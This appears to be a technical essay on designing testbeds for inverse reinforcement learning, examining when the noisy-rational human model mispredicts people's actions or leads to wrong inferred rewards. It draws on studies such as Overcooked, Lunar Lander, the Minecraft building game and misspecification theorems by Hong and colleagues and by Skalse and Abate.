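The difference comes from which other paths are on the robot's list. If the list includes paths worse than the one the person took, the robot can at least learn that the person wanted to avoid those. If all the other paths are better, the person seems to have picked the worst one on purpose. In one such case, the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long walks, when the person disliked both.

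Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, as the peanut example shows. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the square marked as the goal, because a goal sounds like the place to finish. The robot treated the goal as just another source of points, and assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot lost 0.666 points by including this one extra path. Random sets of options are not very realistic, so the averages matter less than how the errors arise.

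In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans list several related errors, including wrong assumptions about what a person knows. Someone walks to a café and finds it closed. If the algorithm assumes they knew it was closed, it may infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. Similarly, a person who keeps forgetting their passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. A plan can also look foolish only because the person knows something the researcher doesn't.

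The recorded actions can also be wrong. An algorithm that learns from video has to infer what people did before it can infer their goals. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it isn't clear that the punch is evidence of the pilot's goals. Even a game with perfect records can have this problem. Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings of people playing an older version of Overcooked, in which the soup started cooking by itself. The game had since changed so that players had to press a button to start cooking. Laidlaw and Dragan added the missing button presses to the recordings, since otherwise the players would have seemed to fill pots and then forget to cook.

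Long-term plans are hard to infer from a recording that is too short. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time, and might score higher than a model that includes the plan but gets a few details wrong. A testbed should therefore record whole episodes, including the outcome the person was working toward.

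Their procrastination example is different because the noisy-rational model does badly even with a complete record. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. The algorithm is given her options, her deadline, and how unpleasant the work is, and it estimates both the amount of noise and how much she cares about finishing. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring enough to do the work. When she does it on day nine, the algorithm attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to its starting point. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting (giving extra weight to discomfort and rewards that are close in time) never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The setup is sound, so the failure comes from the noisy-rational assumption.

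People may also be wrong about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. The researchers kept the noisy-rational formula and looked for the version of the game's physics that made the players' actions most likely. The best match was a game that ran more slowly than the real one.

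They used this result to build an assistant. When a player pressed a button, the assistant worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the action that would take it there in the real one. With this help, players succeeded more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84.

This is good evidence that the slower game is a useful description of how people played, but not that they believed the game was slower. As Reddy and colleagues note, nobody can observe the players' real beliefs, and people who know the true physics may still plan with a simpler version. Slow reactions might also produce similar play. Either way, the noisy-rational model did better with different physics, so part of its original failure came from assuming that people plan with the real physics.

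Practice doesn't always solve the problem. According to the appendix of *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, each player had 9 to 18 practice rounds before the experiment. The appendix also describes a simulated person whose arrow keys do the wrong things, such as moving them down when they press left. Standard IRL, which assumed that this person understood the controls, failed to learn what they wanted. It succeeded after the researchers estimated the person's beliefs from tasks with known goals.

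They needed several such tasks because, with only one, an algorithm can explain any key press by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight to the target. This is another form of the problem in the first check, where a researcher who can freely adjust a person's options and beliefs can make any behaviour look rational. For example, taking the 22-minute route isn't a mistake if the walker has never heard of the 20-minute one.

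The safest solution is to settle these questions without using the behaviour the model has to explain. Researchers could give the walker a map showing both routes, or ask players, before they start, to predict where the spacecraft will go. If people with the map still take the longer route, ignorance of the shorter one is no longer a good explanation.

### 4. A policy that is really noisy-rational

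The last possible source of error is the calculation. In a small environment, a computer can work out the noisy-rational policy almost exactly by repeating two steps, known as soft value iteration:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) is the adjusted value from the example of the three driving routes, and s′ is the state that follows. The computer starts with any set of values and applies both steps to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. Laidlaw and Dragan did this for a small grid world in which a simulated person picks apples.

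Overcooked has too many states for this method, so they trained a neural network by reinforcement learning instead. The network played the game for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward. The result is only an approximation, because training may stop too early or settle on a mediocre strategy. The network also learns mostly from situations that it reaches itself, so it may behave oddly in a kitchen that people have arranged in their own way. Finally, the same network controlled both cooks, whereas the people in the recordings were playing with other people. If such a model predicts human play badly, any of these problems could be the cause, rather than the noisy-rational assumption.

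The error from approximation can be larger than the effect a researcher is trying to measure. Shah and colleagues compared an exact planner with two neural networks they had trained to imitate people's planning. For simulated people who planned perfectly, rewards inferred with the exact planner yielded 98.1% of the maximum, while those inferred with the networks yielded 86.9% and 86.2%.

The results for biased people are more striking. The exact planner made no allowance for any bias, while one of the learned planners had trained on thousands of examples of each. Yet for all five kinds of biased people who acted without random noise, the exact planner earned more, with 87.5% to 98.9% of the maximum compared with 81.0% to 91.8% for the learned one. Someone who saw only these scores might think the biases didn't exist.

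The same problem can make the noisy-rational model look worse than it is. If researchers compare a badly trained noisy-rational policy with a behaviour-cloning model, which learns directly from human data, the difference in scores reflects both the noisy-rational assumption about people and the poor training.

To separate the two, researchers can run the same training code on a version of the environment small enough to solve exactly, then compare the learned action probabilities with the exact ones. They can also train the policy several times. When only one person acts, a given reward function and β have a single noisy-rational policy, so if two runs disagree, at least one is wrong.

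A third test is to simulate a noisy-rational person with a known goal and β, and check whether the whole procedure recovers both. In the coloured grids, Ghosal and colleagues recovered β with an average error of about 0.05. The simulated person's actions should come from an exact solution if possible. If they come from the same flawed network that the procedure uses for inference, the errors in the actions will match the errors in the inference, and the test won't reveal them.

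### Matching symptoms to causes

The way in which a model fails often suggests where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People seem to want something the task doesn't reward | They have goals of their own | Pay by score, and ask people what they were trying to do |
| The model becomes certain of the wrong goal after one or two actions | β is too high | Refit β on tasks with known goals |
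| The model works for comparisons but not for demonstrations | One β covers both kinds of feedback | Fit a separate β for each |
| Nearly everyone ignores the same good option | They don't know about it or can't use it | Show people the option and let them try it |
| People make the same error of control again and again | They misunderstand the controls or the physics | Ask them to predict what their actions will do, then refit the model with those beliefs |
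| People seem to enjoy tedious steps | The recording ends before the reward arrives | Record complete episodes |
| Separate training runs give different policies | Reinforcement learning has not found the noisy-rational policy | Compare with an exact solution in a smaller version |
| The model still fails after all of these checks | People's mistakes follow a pattern | Try a richer human model in the same environment |

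## Measuring how well the model predicts human actions

Once a testbed has passed these checks, the most direct test of the noisy-rational model is how well it predicts the actions of people who know the goal. This test requires recordings of those people, a random guesser for comparison, and a richer human model.

### Running the test

Researchers first divide the recorded people into two groups. They use one group to fit β and train the richer model, and the other only to score the predictions. Dividing up individual actions instead would be a mistake, because a model trained on half of someone's game can do well on the other half by memorizing that person's quirks. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of a game in which two players move objects of different shapes and weights through narrow passages, divided its data by person. Its 36 participants were in two groups,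 and an AI agent trained on one group had never seen anyone from the other. A model can still learn about a new person during the test, as long as it predicts each action only from earlier ones.

With cross-entropy as the measure, a random guesser scores

(1/n) Σₜ log Nₜ

where n is the number of recorded actions and Nₜ is the number of legal actions at time t. With six legal actions at every step, this is log 6, or about 1.79. It helps to add a guesser that knows how often people choose each action but ignores the situation. If people stand still 60% of the time and divide the rest evenly among five other actions, this guesser scores 1.32. A human model with a score of 1.5 would then beat random guessing, but it would predict worse than someone who knew only that people often stand still.

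Researchers should also report how much the result varies between people. Suppose the noisy-rational model's cross-entropy is higher than the richer model's by 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 for four people, and lower by 0.1 for a fifth. The average gap is 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.97. Treating thousands of actions as independent would give a much narrower interval, which would be misleading because recording the same five people for longer reveals little about anyone else.

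### Overcooked

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked and recorded pairs of people playing it. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

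Laidlaw and Dragan used three of the kitchens. In Cramped Room, the players easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on which way to go around a loop. In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and deliver a soup alone. After discarding bad recordings, including games that scored below roughly what one person could earn alone, Carroll and colleagues had 16 games for each of the first two kitchens and 12 for the third, each about three minutes long. Discarding the low-scoring games made the test easier for the noisy-rational model, which assumes that people play fairly well.

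Laidlaw and Dragan trained a behaviour-cloning model on part of the data and used the rest to score all their models. In all three kitchens, neither the noisy-rational model nor a model of perfect play predicted people's actions better than random guessing. Their own model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, predicted them almost as well as the behaviour-cloning model without training on any recordings of people.

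However, much of the noisy-rational model's failure came from a single action, "stay". Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model could score well just by giving it a high probability. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions from the data and from the predictions, the noisy-rational model improved, although it still did worse than the other two. They also tested a model that had no information about the reward and adapted its predictions to the player's earlier actions. It seemed to predict about as well as behaviour cloning until they removed the "stay" actions, and then it predicted poorly.

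The pauses probably come more from the game's clock than from players' judgement. Three minutes of play contained about 1,200 steps, or nearly seven a second, and few people press keys that fast. A noisy-rational model with no reaction time predicts few pauses between key presses. Anyone running this test should therefore report scores with and without pauses. If the model fails only when pauses are included, it fails because people are slower than the simulation, which a designer could fix by slowing the clock.

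The behaviour-cloning model had no memory and predicted each action from the current state of the kitchen. It could learn what people usually do in that state, but could not take into account what a particular player had been doing for the last two minutes. Its good score means that many players shared much of the behaviour that the noisy-rational model failed to predict. Laidlaw and Dragan designed their own model to learn players' personal habits.

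### How a model can learn a habit

In the trajectory version of the noisy-rational model, the exponential of the summed rewards is a product with one factor for each step. This is equivalent to the person following a single known policy and making a fresh random choice at every step. Once the policy is known, past choices don't help predict future ones, just as past rolls of a die known to be fair don't help predict the next roll.

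The Boltzmann policy distribution applies the exponential to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The person draws one policy at the start and keeps it, and is more likely to draw a policy with a higher J(π). An observer doesn't know which policy the person drew, but each action gives evidence about which one it is.

The person who takes a 22-minute route to work instead of a 20-minute one shows how this works. Suppose there are only two possible policies, one that takes the longer route 95% of the time and one that takes it 5% of the time. Their average journeys are 21.9 and 20.1 minutes. If β is 1 per minute and each policy's value is minus its average journey time, the calculation goes as follows:

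1. Before the first day, the policy that favours the longer route has a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹·⁸), or about 14%. The model therefore gives the longer route an 18% chance.
2. The walker takes the longer route. This is 19 times as likely under one policy as under the other, so the probability that the walker has the longer-route policy rises to 76%.
3. The model now gives the longer route a 73% chance on day two. If the walker takes it again, the figure for day three is 94%.

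The noisy-rational model would still say 12% on day three. (The full version adds up rewards over the whole future, so for the same β it would start out more sceptical of the longer route.)

In Overcooked, a policy has to specify what to do in every possible state of the kitchen, so there are too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network whose input is the state of the kitchen plus 1,000 random numbers. Each set of numbers produces a different simulated cook. The training favoured both high scores and variety among the cooks. The researchers then had 50,000 simulated cooks play one game each, and trained a second network to predict a cook's next action from the earlier ones. Given a recording of a real player, the second network can adapt its predictions to the player's habits within a single game.

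Habits in one place can also help predict behaviour in another. In the small grid world where a simulated person picks apples, Laidlaw and Dragan used only two random numbers. After training, one controlled which way the person went around an obstacle on the way to the tree, and the other the way back. From only a few actions, the model could predict which way the person would go next time.

They tried this with simulated people who took their usual direction anywhere from half the time to every time. As expected, the Boltzmann policy distribution had its biggest advantage with the most consistent people. Surprisingly, it also beat the noisy-rational model on people who chose a direction at random on each trip, because these people never turned back halfway and the noisy-rational model always assigned some probability to their doing so. A better score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a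 model captures the pattern its designers had in mind.

Real play provides more direct evidence of habits. In each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan found a situation that a player reached several times in one game, making the same poor move each time. The noisy-rational model kept predicting a better move, while the Boltzmann policy distribution adjusted its predictions. Of two versions of their model, the one that assumed people were more consistent predicted better in all three kitchens.

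### The Minecraft testbed

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game produced much larger gaps between models. Laidlaw and colleagues took its goals from houses that people had built in Minecraft and shrank some of the larger ones to fit. At each step, a player can do nothing, move, break a block or place one. The person sees the goal as a transparent blueprint over the building site and has an unlimited supply of blocks.

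Four of the five people in the recordings had played Minecraft before. The person built alone in half of the 18 episodes, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. People building alone were told to work quickly and efficiently, which is close to what the reward function measures.

They compared eight human models, four of which are in the table below. Two of the four learned from the reward alone. One used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with a bonus for random behaviour that makes it approximately noisy-rational. The other used AlphaZero, which searches through possible future actions before choosing one. The behaviour-cloning model learned from the recordings. The last model, piKL, searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what the behaviour-cloning model would do.

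| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with helper | House built after 5 min | House built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (approximately noisy-rational) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Best behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Best piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The PPO model's 12.23 is worse than random guessing only if the figure uses natural logarithms. It probably does, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained their models with the PyTorch software library, whose standard cross-entropy function uses them. With base-2 logarithms, guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would score 14.3, so the PPO model would be better than chance.

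The game's list of actions has 23,107 entries, so a random guesser would score 10.0 using natural logarithms. Nearly half of these actions hand a block to another player, which is useless to someone building alone. Excluding them lowers the random guesser's score to 9.4. The PPO model did worse than both baselines, with a score equivalent to guessing evenly among about 205,000 actions, many more than the game has. The behaviour-cloning model's score is equivalent to guessing evenly among fewer than seven.

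Even 9.4 is too easy a standard, because most actions are illegal at any moment and the models give those a probability of zero. If 200 actions were typically legal, a guesser limited to those would score 5.3 and would beat AlphaZero as well. On the completeness measure from economics, with behaviour cloning as the best achievable score, AlphaZero gets 0.38 against a guesser with 20,000 actions and −0.46 against one with 200. Both are below the one-half cutoff suggested earlier, but only the second means that AlphaZero predicted worse than chance.

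### What a large gap can hide

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model of an Overcooked player assigns a probability of 0.9 to 95% of the player's actions and 10⁻²⁰ to each of the rest. Its cross-entropy is 2.40, nearly all of it from the misses. That is worse than the 1.79 from random guessing, even though the model predicts 19 out of 20 actions correctly.

One remedy is to set a minimum probability. When Carroll and colleagues scored their models on people playing with AI partners, they counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. In the example above, this would lower the score from 2.40 to 0.45. The minimum helped most with the models that had trained only by playing with other AI agents, because those were most often confident and wrong. The choice of minimum is a judgement call that greatly affects the result, so researchers should make it before they see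 the scores and also report the share of actions predicted correctly.

Fitting β would be better still, and the 12.23 does not come from a fitted model. Laidlaw and colleagues gave the PPO model a fixed bonus for randomness and report no adjustment to match people's actions. A fitted model should score no worse than a guesser, so the figure combines two problems. People's behaviour has patterns the model can't represent, and the model's probabilities are far too extreme. An easy way to separate these problems is to raise the PPO model's probabilities to some power between 0 and 1, rescale them to add up to 1, and choose the power that best fits one group of people. In the step-by-step formula, this is the same as lowering β without changing the action values. I expect this would shrink the gap a lot but probably not eliminate it.

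To make AlphaZero build faster, the researchers took away 0.2 points each time it did nothing. People faced no such penalty, so the model had an extra reason never to pause. As in Overcooked, some of its failure to predict human actions may come from people needing time to look around and press keys, and removing the pauses would show how much.

The evidence that people's earlier actions matter is better. The best behaviour-cloning model had a memory and received the person's previous action as an input. Without the memory, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13, and without the previous action it rose to 2.40. Under the noisy-rational model, neither should help once the state and the goal are known. But the improvement need not come from habits in the walker's sense, because someone walking forward tends to keep walking forward, and a memory also helps a model distinguish skilled players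 from beginners.

The richer model's score depends on how carefully researchers train it. Without dropout, a standard technique that discourages memorization, the same behaviour-cloning model scored 2.56. The published scores also have no confidence intervals, and five people is a very small sample. This uncertainty hardly affects whether PPO or behaviour cloning predicts better, since their scores differ by more than ten points, but it matters much more when comparing behaviour cloning with piKL, where the gap is 0.09.

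The behaviour-cloning model predicted human actions best but built poorly. After five minutes, it had finished 17% of the house, compared with 42% for people. Cross-entropy doesn't reveal this problem because it always tests the model in situations that real people reached. When the model builds by itself, a small mistake can lead to a situation that isn't in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. Laidlaw and colleagues think these mistakes accumulated.

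piKL corrects for this by planning ahead. A single setting controls how closely it follows the behaviour-cloning model. At the loosest of three settings, it had built 60% of the house after five minutes and had a cross-entropy of 2.28. At the strictest, the figures were 36% and 1.91. The researchers chose the middle setting partly because it built at about the same speed as people, so the close match in the table isn't independent evidence that piKL behaves like them. Still, they preferred it to the slightly better predictor when they trained their assistant. A human model that has to act in a testbed should be judged on what it gets done as well as on its predictions.

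### Richer models that keep the formula

Some researchers keep the noisy-rational model's exponential formula and change one assumption around it, which requires much less data than behaviour cloning. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) changes how the model treats similar options. If three of four equally good paths are nearly identical, the noisy-rational model gives each path a probability of one quarter. The modified model gives the distinct path one half and the others one sixth each, and its predictions came closer to how often people actually chose each option.

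*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models people who choose well but forget what they have seen. The simulated person starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze, looks at an object in a room at the bottom, and has to walk to the matching object at one end of the crossbar. At every step, each memory of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. The person then acts noisily rationally on whatever they still remember.

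Different values of θ produce recognizably different mistakes. With a perfect memory, the person looks once and goes straight to the right end. At θ = 0.4 they spend longer looking, at θ = 0.7 they sometimes walk back to check, and at θ = 1 they guess without looking. Someone who assumed a perfect memory might conclude that the person at θ = 0.7 enjoys walking up and down the hallway. Earlier actions help to predict later ones, as with the Boltzmann policy distribution, but here they do so by revealing how forgetful the person is.

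After watching 100 steps, the method estimated θ with an average error of less than 0.01, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on simulated people who forgot exactly as the model assumes. Their results show that an observer can measure forgetfulness from behaviour if the model is right, but they don't show how well the model predicts real people. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that its account of memory is probably too simple to predict them well.

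## Measuring the error in the inferred reward

A human model can predict people's behavior badly and still lead to the right conclusion about their goals, or predict it well and lead to the wrong one. A testbed for reward inference therefore needs a separate measurement that compares the inferred reward function with the one the researchers assigned.

### Good predictions from a worthless reward

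The maze simulations by Shah and colleagues contain a striking example. After inferring the rewards in a maze, the researchers left the rewards where they were, changed the walls, and checked how often each method predicted the simulated person's next move. These results are for a person who always plans perfectly:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of the maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
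| Exact planner that makes no allowance for bias | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network that first learns planning from mazes with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network that learns planning and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted the person's moves earned almost no reward. The exact planner earned nearly all the available reward, even though its predictions were only slightly better than guessing at random among the five possible moves. Several moves were often equally good, which limits any method's accuracy but doesn't explain why the exact planner predicted so much worse than the others.

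The network in the bottom row had the problem Mindermann and Armstrong described. It learned a planner and a reward function together, and errors in one can cancel errors in the other. An AI that acts on the inferred reward plans in its own way, so the errors no longer cancel. On the podcast AXRP, Shah said the inferred rewards were close to arbitrary. Good and bad squares were about equally common, so pursuing random goals would earn roughly zero on average. The network scored 2.6% for all 12 kinds of simulated person, as one would expect if their behaviour hardly influenced the inferred reward.

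The exact planner probably succeeds for a simpler reason. An agent can earn nearly all the reward in one of these mazes by finding the best square and staying there. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfect planning therefore works well as long as the person eventually reaches that square, even if the planner mispredicts the moves along the way.

Two reasonable methods can also have similar prediction scores but earn very different rewards. One of the simulated people acted noisily and gave in to small nearby rewards. A network that assumed noisy rationality predicted 59.8% of this person's moves, and a network that had learned the bias predicted 60.4%. The first earned 77.3% of the maximum reward and the second 98.5%.

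All these predictions used the inferred reward. The test in the previous section used the true reward, which makes it much more informative, because a wrong inferred reward can no longer compensate for a wrong human model. There is a theorem about how much we can conclude about reward inference from a good score on that test.

### A limit on the reward error

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a human model by its divergence from the person's real behaviour:

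D = Σₐ π\*(a | s) log [ π\*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) ]

π\* gives the person's real probabilities and π̃ the model's, both under the true reward. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which equals the model's cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy any model could achieve, so it leaves out the surprise that comes from the person's own randomness. Hong and colleagues average it over the situations the person reaches.

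Suppose a few numbers θ describe the reward function, with θ\* the true values and θ̃ the values inferred with the model. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the theorem says that

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The constant c describes how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward function from another. If a small change in θ would change people's behaviour a lot, c is large and the limit is tight.

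With plenty of data, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. For each possible θ, compute the model's average surprise at the person's actions. Under log-concavity, the resulting curve is a bowl with a curvature of at least c, and the inferred θ̃ lies at the bottom.
2. At the true θ\*, the model's surprise exceeds the lowest achievable surprise by exactly the average divergence.
3. The bottom of the bowl can't be below the lowest achievable surprise, so θ\* is at most that far above the bottom.
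4. In a bowl with a curvature of at least c, a point at height h above the bottom is at a squared distance of at most 2h/c from it.

For example, a cook chooses between onions and tomatoes, and θ is how much more the cook values onion soup. The model gives onions a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). In fact, the cook has no preference (θ\* = 0) but takes onions 62% of the time because they are on the nearer shelf. The inferred θ is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The divergence is 0.030. If θ could be anything from −2 to 2, c is about 0.105 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.58, which is more than twice the actual error.

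Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence itself for people who discount the future too heavily or misjudge how the environment works. These limits grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but they can be too loose to be useful. For example, in a grid with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the limit is 500 if the person's discount factor is really 0.97. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

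### Where the limit fails

Log-concavity means, roughly, that each action is evidence for one region of reward functions. As θ moves further from that region, the action only becomes less likely. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never cause this person to switch to vanilla.

Their counterexample is a grid of nine squares in which going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Suppose another direction is always worth 6. If θ is 0 or 10, going up is worth 10 and the person nearly always does it. If θ is 5, going up is worth only 5 and the person usually takes the other direction. Someone who always goes up could therefore have a θ near 0 or near 10, so the curve has two low points instead of the bowl's one. A slight error in the human model can make the wrong point the lower one, and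 the estimate then jumps from one end of the range to the other.

This can happen whenever one action leads to several different rewards. In Overcooked, for instance, reaching for a dish may be the first step of more than one plan, so a designer shouldn't assume log-concavity.

Hong and colleagues prove a much more pessimistic result for environments with continuous actions when they don't assume log-concavity. For any human model and any set of recordings, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

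Suppose people choose a position on a slider, and someone chooses 0.7312. The constructed person behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward function they are far more likely to choose positions very close to 0.7312. This range is so narrow that they still rarely choose a position inside it, so the divergence stays tiny. Yet the recorded choice is strong evidence for that one reward function, and an observer who doesn't know about the quirk will infer a different one.

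Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because their quirks would have to fall exactly on the recorded actions. The construction is impossible in a game with six buttons, because there is no range of actions to narrow. But the theorem shows that a small average prediction error can't guarantee a small reward error without some further assumption about people.

### Which mistakes each human model tolerates

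In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which departures from a human model leave the inferred reward essentially correct. They assume unlimited data, so their algorithm is given the exact probability that the person takes each action in each state. It returns a reward function that would produce this behaviour if the human model were true.

An inferred reward function can be "essentially correct" by two standards. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function. The stronger standard requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if an AI can't find the best policy and has to settle for a good one.

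| Assumed human model | People for whom it finds the right best policies | People for whom it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Only those who fit the model exactly | None |
| Noisy-rational, with values that assume perfect play later | Anyone who takes the best action most often in every state and every other action sometimes | Those who fit the model with any β |
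| Noisy-rational, with values that count the options left open | No simple description | Those who fit the model with any weight on randomness |

The bottom row is the version that credits a shared road with all the good routes beyond it. Skalse and Abate call it maximal causal entropy and reserve "Boltzmann-rational" for the middle row. The bottom row tolerates less under the weaker standard because a person who fits it may prefer a worse action that keeps more options open.

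The middle row is the most useful for a testbed designer. In it, the person's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, provided that the best action is always the most common one. A cook who takes the best action 40% of the time and makes the same mistake 35% of the time causes no problem, even though the noisy-rational formula may predict those mistakes badly. The condition fails for the person who always takes the 22-minute route to work, because their most common action is the worse one. Researchers who know the true reward can look for such cases by counting the states in which people's most common action isn't the best.

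This guarantee also requires a reward function flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of behaviour exactly. An algorithm that describes the reward with three numbers usually can't do this, so it has to trade off how well it fits behaviour in some states against how well it fits behaviour in others.

With unlimited data, an error in β does no harm under either standard, because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β did harm when there were only a few pieces of feedback.

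### Slightly wrong about time or physics

None of the models in the table is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose someone can go straight to an exit, which is worth 1, or pass through a side room first. They value the side room at 2 and don't care about anything after it, so they usually go through it. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could explain this with a reward of 2 for entering the room. A reward of 38 for entering and −40 for leaving would fit equally well, since 38 − 0.9 × 40 is also 2.

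If the person's discount factor is really 0.95, the second explanation makes the side room worth 38 − 0.95 × 40 = 0. An AI that plans with the correct discount factor and this inferred reward would go straight to the exit, against the person's wishes. The same problem can occur with a smaller error in the discount factor. If the inferred factor is 0.900 and the true one is 0.901, rewards of 1,802 and −2,000 have the same effect.

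Wrong assumptions about physics cause similar trouble. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a person walks on an icy grid. Stepping right takes them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third. Consider two reward functions:

| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
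|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Either diagonal to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Either diagonal to the left | −1 | −2 |

On ice, stepping right is worth 1 on average and stepping left is worth −1 under both A and B, so the person behaves the same way under either. Once the ice melts and every step goes straight, going right is better under A and going left is better under B.

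Even with a perfect human model, recordings from the icy grid can't reveal which reward function is correct, so no method can guarantee that a reward inferred there will work on dry ground. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper shows that the same problem arises when the discount factor changes. Changing the starting position is safe, because reward functions that share the same best policies still share them wherever the person starts.

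The 2024 paper measures how large these errors can get. It uses the STARC distance, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all unrelated pairs have a distance close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the physics can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more, and that an arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can produce a distance close to 1.

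### Whether the two groups disagree

Hong and colleagues call the message of their theorems optimistic, whereas Skalse and Abate see in theirs a serious challenge to using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want. Part of the difference comes from how they measure error. If a cook values onion soup just 0.01 more than tomato soup and β is 1, the cook chooses onion soup 50.25% of the time. A cook who values it 0.01 less chooses it 49.75% of the time. Mistaking one cook for the other gives a squared error of only 0.0004, but a STARC distance of 1, the largest possible, because the two cooks rank the soups in opposite orders.

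Neither measure is wrong. The mistake hardly matters for an assistant that serves only this cook, but it could matter a great deal if someone later uses the same reward function to choose the menu for a thousand people who care more. Skalse and Abate object to the squared error because of cases like these two cooks. They show that setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because one can always add large rewards that cancel out, such as 36 for entering the side room and −40 for leaving it.

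The two groups differ more deeply in which reward functions they consider. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits the recordings best. In the side-room example, infinitely many reward functions fit equally well, so the bottom of the bowl is flat in some directions, c is zero, and 2/c is infinite. Hong and colleagues can therefore limit the harm from a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate can prove that no limit exists. Skalse and Abate criticize both the assumption of a single best fit, which they say fails in most real cases, and log-concavity, which they consider opaque and largely unexamined.

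Their own standard is strict in a different way, because a single bad pair of reward functions, however bizarre, is enough to deny a human model any guarantee. They acknowledge that the worst case may be rare, and that ruling out implausible reward functions might restore some guarantees, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a plain-language account of the 2023 results, describes the noisy-rational model as robust to at least moderate misspecification, which is much milder in tone than the later paper.

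The theorems are therefore compatible, and a testbed's design determines which are more relevant. The assumptions of Hong and colleagues are reasonable when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but errors like those in Skalse and Abate's examples are a real danger when a neural network can assign any reward to any movement. The Minecraft testbed is closer to the first case despite its enormous number of possible goals, because every goal is a house and every correct block earns one point.

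### Simulated people with known biases

*Human irrationality* measured the typical size of errors in the inferred reward, which worst-case theorems don't establish. It tested eight departures from perfect rationality, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism, and an exaggerated sense of control. Simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 actions and calculated the probability of each reward function. Its score was the surprisal of the true reward function, which is higher when the observer gives that function a lower probability.

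When the observer knew the person's exact bias, seven of the eight departures could make inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people's sense of gains and losses flattens out as the amounts grow. Biased behaviour can be more informative because perfect behaviour is often the same for many different goals. Someone who always picks tea over coffee reveals nothing about the strength of the preference, whereas a noisy-rational person with a known β reveals it through how often they pick coffee.

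Short-sightedness can also be informative. In one of the paper's grids, a person can walk around a hole to a reward worth 4 or go to a smaller, closer reward. A perfect planner takes the long way whether the small reward is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the small reward only if it is worth 1, so an observer who knows the person is short-sighted can tell which value it has.

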